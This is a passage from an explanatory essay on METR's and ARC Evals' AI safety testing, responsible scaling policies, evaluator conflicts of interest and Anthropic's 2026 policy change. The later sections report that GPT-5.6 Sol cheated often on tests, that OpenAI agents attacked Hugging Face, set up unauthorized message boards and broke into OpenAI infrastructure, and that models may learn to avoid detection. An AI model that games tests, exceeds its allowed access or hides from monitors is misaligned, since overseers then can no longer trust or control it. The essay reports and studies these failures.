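ARC's backup plan was still to explain how neural networks produce their behavior. It would use the explanations to predict what a model would do in new situations, then train the model against any bad behavior it predicted. Christiano thought such explanations very likely exist, but he put the chance that finding them would be practical at less than 50 percent. ARC could not yet fully explain even very simple networks. Christiano estimated about a 10 percent chance that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals in time, and thought its work might reduce the risk of AI takeover from, for example, 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

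Some readers thought Christiano was too optimistic about existing methods. One argued that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning, which is unlikely to work for superhuman systems. If so, testing would uncover more problems, and there would be even fewer ways to fix them.

The best reply in defense of testing starts from Christiano's own estimates. He thought existing methods could work in principle in the other 70 to 80 percent of cases, but that developers might still lose control by applying them badly. He called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. Tests can show developers where their safeguards fall short while they can still improve them. If existing methods break down, ARC's plan will probably fail too, so any extra time testing provides to find another solution could matter a great deal.

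Barnes had offered another reason for hope in 2024. She imagined a ten-point scale of capability on which a model could do a lot of alignment research at level 5 and carry out an elaborate scheme at level 6. If monitoring and other restrictions held a model back by two points, it would need to reach level 8 to scheme despite them. Developers would then have three levels in which AI could help solve the harder problem.

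The numbers were only an illustration, and the gap shrinks if models can reason without people seeing it, as Barnes later feared. Christiano also doubted that the help would be good enough. He expected AI to speed up many things, but he thought its conceptual research would remain "slop" that people would struggle to check. In November 2026, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by the newest models useful, which gives his doubt some support.

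## Working with OpenAI and Anthropic: access, commitments and independence

Testing can gain time only if AI companies give testers access and act on the results. In 2022 and 2023, no law required companies to do either. ARC Evals worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on terms the companies were willing to accept.

### How the partnerships arose

OpenAI approached the team through its red-teaming program, in which outsiders tested GPT-4, and Anthropic gave it early access to Claude. Barnes told Filan that companies also offered free research credits, permission to fine-tune a model, or help from one of their own researchers. Often a company simply asked for an evaluation, and the team would answer that it was still working out what a good evaluation was but could do some testing as practice.

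Barnes left OpenAI partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, according to *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (Henshall, 2024). She described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be a more effective advocate for safety from outside the company.

The team did its evaluations under nondisclosure agreements. It had to ask the model's developer for permission before publishing related research, and it had no say in whether the developer released the model. If the team had found that GPT-4 could replicate itself, it could have warned OpenAI, but it would have needed OpenAI's consent to warn the public.

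### Research collaboration, not auditing

Barnes called these projects "research collaborations, not audits". An auditor normally has an agreed standard to check a company against, enough access to do so, and a duty to report the result. ARC Evals had no agreed standard, could not fine-tune GPT-4, and had no official role in reporting its findings.

METR aimed to build expertise outside the companies, so that somebody independent could recommend tests and judge whether a test showed that a model was safe. Barnes compared this with other industries, where one organization may work out how to measure safety, another may run the crash tests, and a third may check that everyone followed the procedures. METR wanted to help with any such arrangement but had not committed to a particular role.

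Many people nevertheless believed METR was already inspecting the companies. In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, wrote a post correcting them. Barnes told Filan she was confused by the misunderstanding, since her team had tried to be clear. But ARC Evals had written on its home page that it partnered with Anthropic and OpenAI "to evaluate their AI systems", and that it might one day certify companies that met its safety standards. Readers could easily have mistaken that for an inspection program, even though ARC Evals described the work there as early and experimental. Barnes said she felt bad if METR had given the impression that outside oversight already existed, because the world still needed such oversight.

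### From one standard to separate limits

The team had no authority over companies, so it looked for commitments they might make voluntarily. In discussions from about late 2022, Barnes, Christiano and Wijk first considered asking each company to make a case that its model was safe, which reviewers would assess. They later leaned toward a common standard specifying which tests companies should run, when to run them, and what precautions the results required.

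Barnes had reasons to think companies would agree. They would give up little by promising to stop at a danger sign they did not expect to see soon. A common standard would also reduce the pressure to race, because a company that stopped would know its rivals had promised to stop too. Once a few friendly companies had adopted the standard, governments could make it compulsory.

The common standard was hard to write because the companies were so different and nobody knew which dangerous abilities would appear first. Google already had teams and isolated computers for protecting Gmail data, so it could meet some security requirements fairly easily, while OpenAI had no such team. Anthropic and OpenAI might find it easier to study a model's abilities in detail. A rule that suited every case needed exceptions within exceptions, and a simple rule would have been far stricter than necessary for some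 companies. The team decided to let each company set its own limits and hoped that outside pressure would gradually tighten them.

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023, defining levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. Barnes said the idea of firm limits on scaling came mostly from her team, but she allowed for "some amount of independent development" at Anthropic.

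ARC Evals explained its own version a week later in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which credits Christiano with much of the content. ARC Evals thought a company should state which abilities would make further scaling unsafe, what protections it has, and how it will test for early warning signs. The company should also be prepared to pause if it can't improve its protections quickly enough, and outsiders should be able to check that it is keeping its promises.

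If a model became able to guide people through making a biological weapon, for example, its developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and protect the model's weights from theft. If the developer could not control what users did, it would have to stop using the model, even internally. If it could not secure the weights, it would have to avoid developing more models with that ability until it could.

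METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not want them to replace regulation. In October 2023 it revised its wording on this point, after readers worried that it would seem to offer responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a good substitute for laws.

By mid-2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies, and other companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to write them. Barnes liked Anthropic's policy for its clear commitments to stop scaling under certain conditions. Her impression was that the security section of OpenAI's policy promised good security but didn't commit the company to stop without it.

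### Conflicts of interest

Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, pointed out to Henshall that evaluators risk losing access if they criticize a company. Even without a threat from the company, a researcher who hopes to test its next model has a reason to describe the current one gently, and outsiders cannot check that description against evidence kept private by a nondisclosure agreement. The risk of a softened description was greater in the team's early work because its verdicts depended so much on judgment calls, such as deciding which of a model's mistakes a developer could easily fix.

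Barnes largely accepted this objection. METR was trying to pressure companies while keeping the right to test their models, and she thought it would be better if governments required companies to grant access.

Leahy also accused evaluators of possible "safetywashing", meaning companies could use immature tests to justify continuing dangerous work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's xAI, argued that testing had distracted people from measures such as liability laws. Barnes agreed that the best solution would be to stop building larger models until people understood the risks better. She argued that, without such a halt, a company publishing a flawed plan that others could improve was better than it publishing none.

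Barnes's personal ties to OpenAI were another reason to question the independence of ARC Evals' work. When she left the company, she owned equity in it and signed an agreement not to disparage it or reveal that the agreement existed. She still had a financial interest in OpenAI and was bound by the agreement when she led an outside test of GPT-4.

Barnes told Filan that she had understood the agreement to allow true and reasonable criticism, such as saying that a model had a particular problem. Her understanding came partly from asking the OpenAI employee who handled her departure, which she conceded was not how people should get legal advice. She had also largely forgotten the clause. Confidentiality rules already covered most of what she might have said about OpenAI, so the clause mattered mainly for comments on public information.

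Barnes made a legally binding pledge to give away 80 percent of her equity through the charity Founders Pledge, though she could not remember when. She sold all of the equity in 2023. METR also came to require its staff to sell any financial interests in companies developing the kind of systems it tests. These steps dealt with the financial conflict for METR's later work, but they do not fully answer the objection about GPT-4, because the team began testing it in 2022, when Barnes still owned the equity.

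Barnes's two named advisers, Karnofsky and Christiano, both had close ties to Anthropic, whose models she tested. Karnofsky, who also helped to lead ARC's funder Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Christiano and Dario Amodei had written together about debate, and Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board.

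METR's rule about financial interests applies to staff, so it does not cover an adviser's family ties. One critic who considered METR insufficiently independent for these reasons conceded that no other organization was better placed to do the work. The ties existed because the field was small and many of the people who worried most about dangerous AI had worked together before founding companies and nonprofits. They gave outsiders good reason to want more evidence than the confidentiality agreements allowed them to see, though they are not evidence that anyone softened a finding.

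### Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause

Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of the model's safety. Anthropic blamed a collective action problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

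The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers of models that could automate AI research make a strong case that even teams backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Regardless of what its rivals do, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects aimed at reaching "unprecedented levels of security", close monitoring of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments, tougher testing of its safeguards and externally reviewed risk reports. Anthropic does not guarantee that these measures will make such models safe enough. It will follow the stricter industry recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

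ARC Evals had anticipated this problem in 2023 and suggested an escape clause. A company could continue scaling if it judged that its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

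Anthropic instead removed its unilateral promise in advance, acknowledging that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Under the escape clause, passing the limit would have required an explicit warning. Anthropic still promises to publish a risk report every three to six months explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, but these reports do not commit it to stop.

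Barnes had praised Anthropic's policy for its firm commitments, but what happened to the policy shows that such commitments mean little when a company can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. The reason it gave in February was competitive pressure, which a common standard was supposed to relieve. Separate limits were easier for companies to adopt, but each company could still decide that its rivals had made its promise too hard to keep. A common standard might have failed too, since the companies would first have had to agree on one.

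RSPs did achieve another of the team's aims, to give governments something to build on. GovAI wrote that RSPs had served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic now argues that third parties should decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether each case is good enough. This is close to the first idea Barnes, Christiano and Wijk considered in 2022.

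### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had much better access in 2026 than in the GPT-4 test. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol that June, METR (2026) tested both the final model and a version without its guardrails. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before answering. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. They had an informal understanding with METR that they would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change any conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI had the final say over what METR could publish, much as it had in 2022, but METR now explained this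 at the top of its report.

METR also relied on OpenAI for some of its evidence. Sol cheated so often that METR's estimate of its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either number robust. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had provided.

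METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misbehavior, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR also warned that a later model that misbehaved less might only have learned to avoid detection. To rule that out, an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which normal pre-release testing does not provide.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

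METR published its report on Sol on June 26. In the second week of July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 5 percent of the agents used Sol, and almost all the others used an unreleased research model, which an evaluation of Sol could not have assessed. OpenAI researchers later said that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. It is unclear when OpenAI first recognized the pattern, but the attack lasted for days, which weakens the reassurance METR had drawn from the company's monitoring.

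OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at its offices. Wijk, who had helped develop the idea of RSPs, and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, while Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Axios called the two nonprofits "independent testing organizations" in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

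After the attack, METR listed the access that independent researchers would need for a thorough investigation, The Decoder reported. OpenAI provided some of it.

| Access needed | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Sol only; OpenAI had deactivated the research model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
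| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to find the cause | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned fixes were also out of scope. The investigators had little time to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to Sol, even though some of the attacking agents had used the same model. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

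METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

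Some readers argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the American agency that investigates plane crashes. However, after planning for a visit of only two days, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they reported gaps. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions, but wrote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected their judgment when drafting and editing. Leahy had warned in 2024 that dependence on access could have this kind of influence.

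METR continued to work under voluntary arrangements. In September, four years after the first tests of GPT-4, it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that it had done in partnership with Anthropic. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes such projects as partly a way to "pilot third-party evaluator arrangements".

### Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation board

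In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. METR has no comparable authority over the companies whose models it tests.

OpenAI made commitments about its governance during reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so this oversight does not depend entirely on the company's goodwill. But the Foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so its board has to oversee the safety of a business whose success benefits the Foundation.

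Christiano will keep his job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This prevents an OpenAI Foundation director from judging the company or its competitors for the government. The government also loses his help with evaluations, which had been part of his work there.

Christiano's recusal applies to his government job and does not address his links to METR. He is married to Cotra, who published her findings about OpenAI with Wijk and Greenblatt two weeks before the Foundation announced his appointment. METR would have to deal with that conflict before sending her to investigate OpenAI again.
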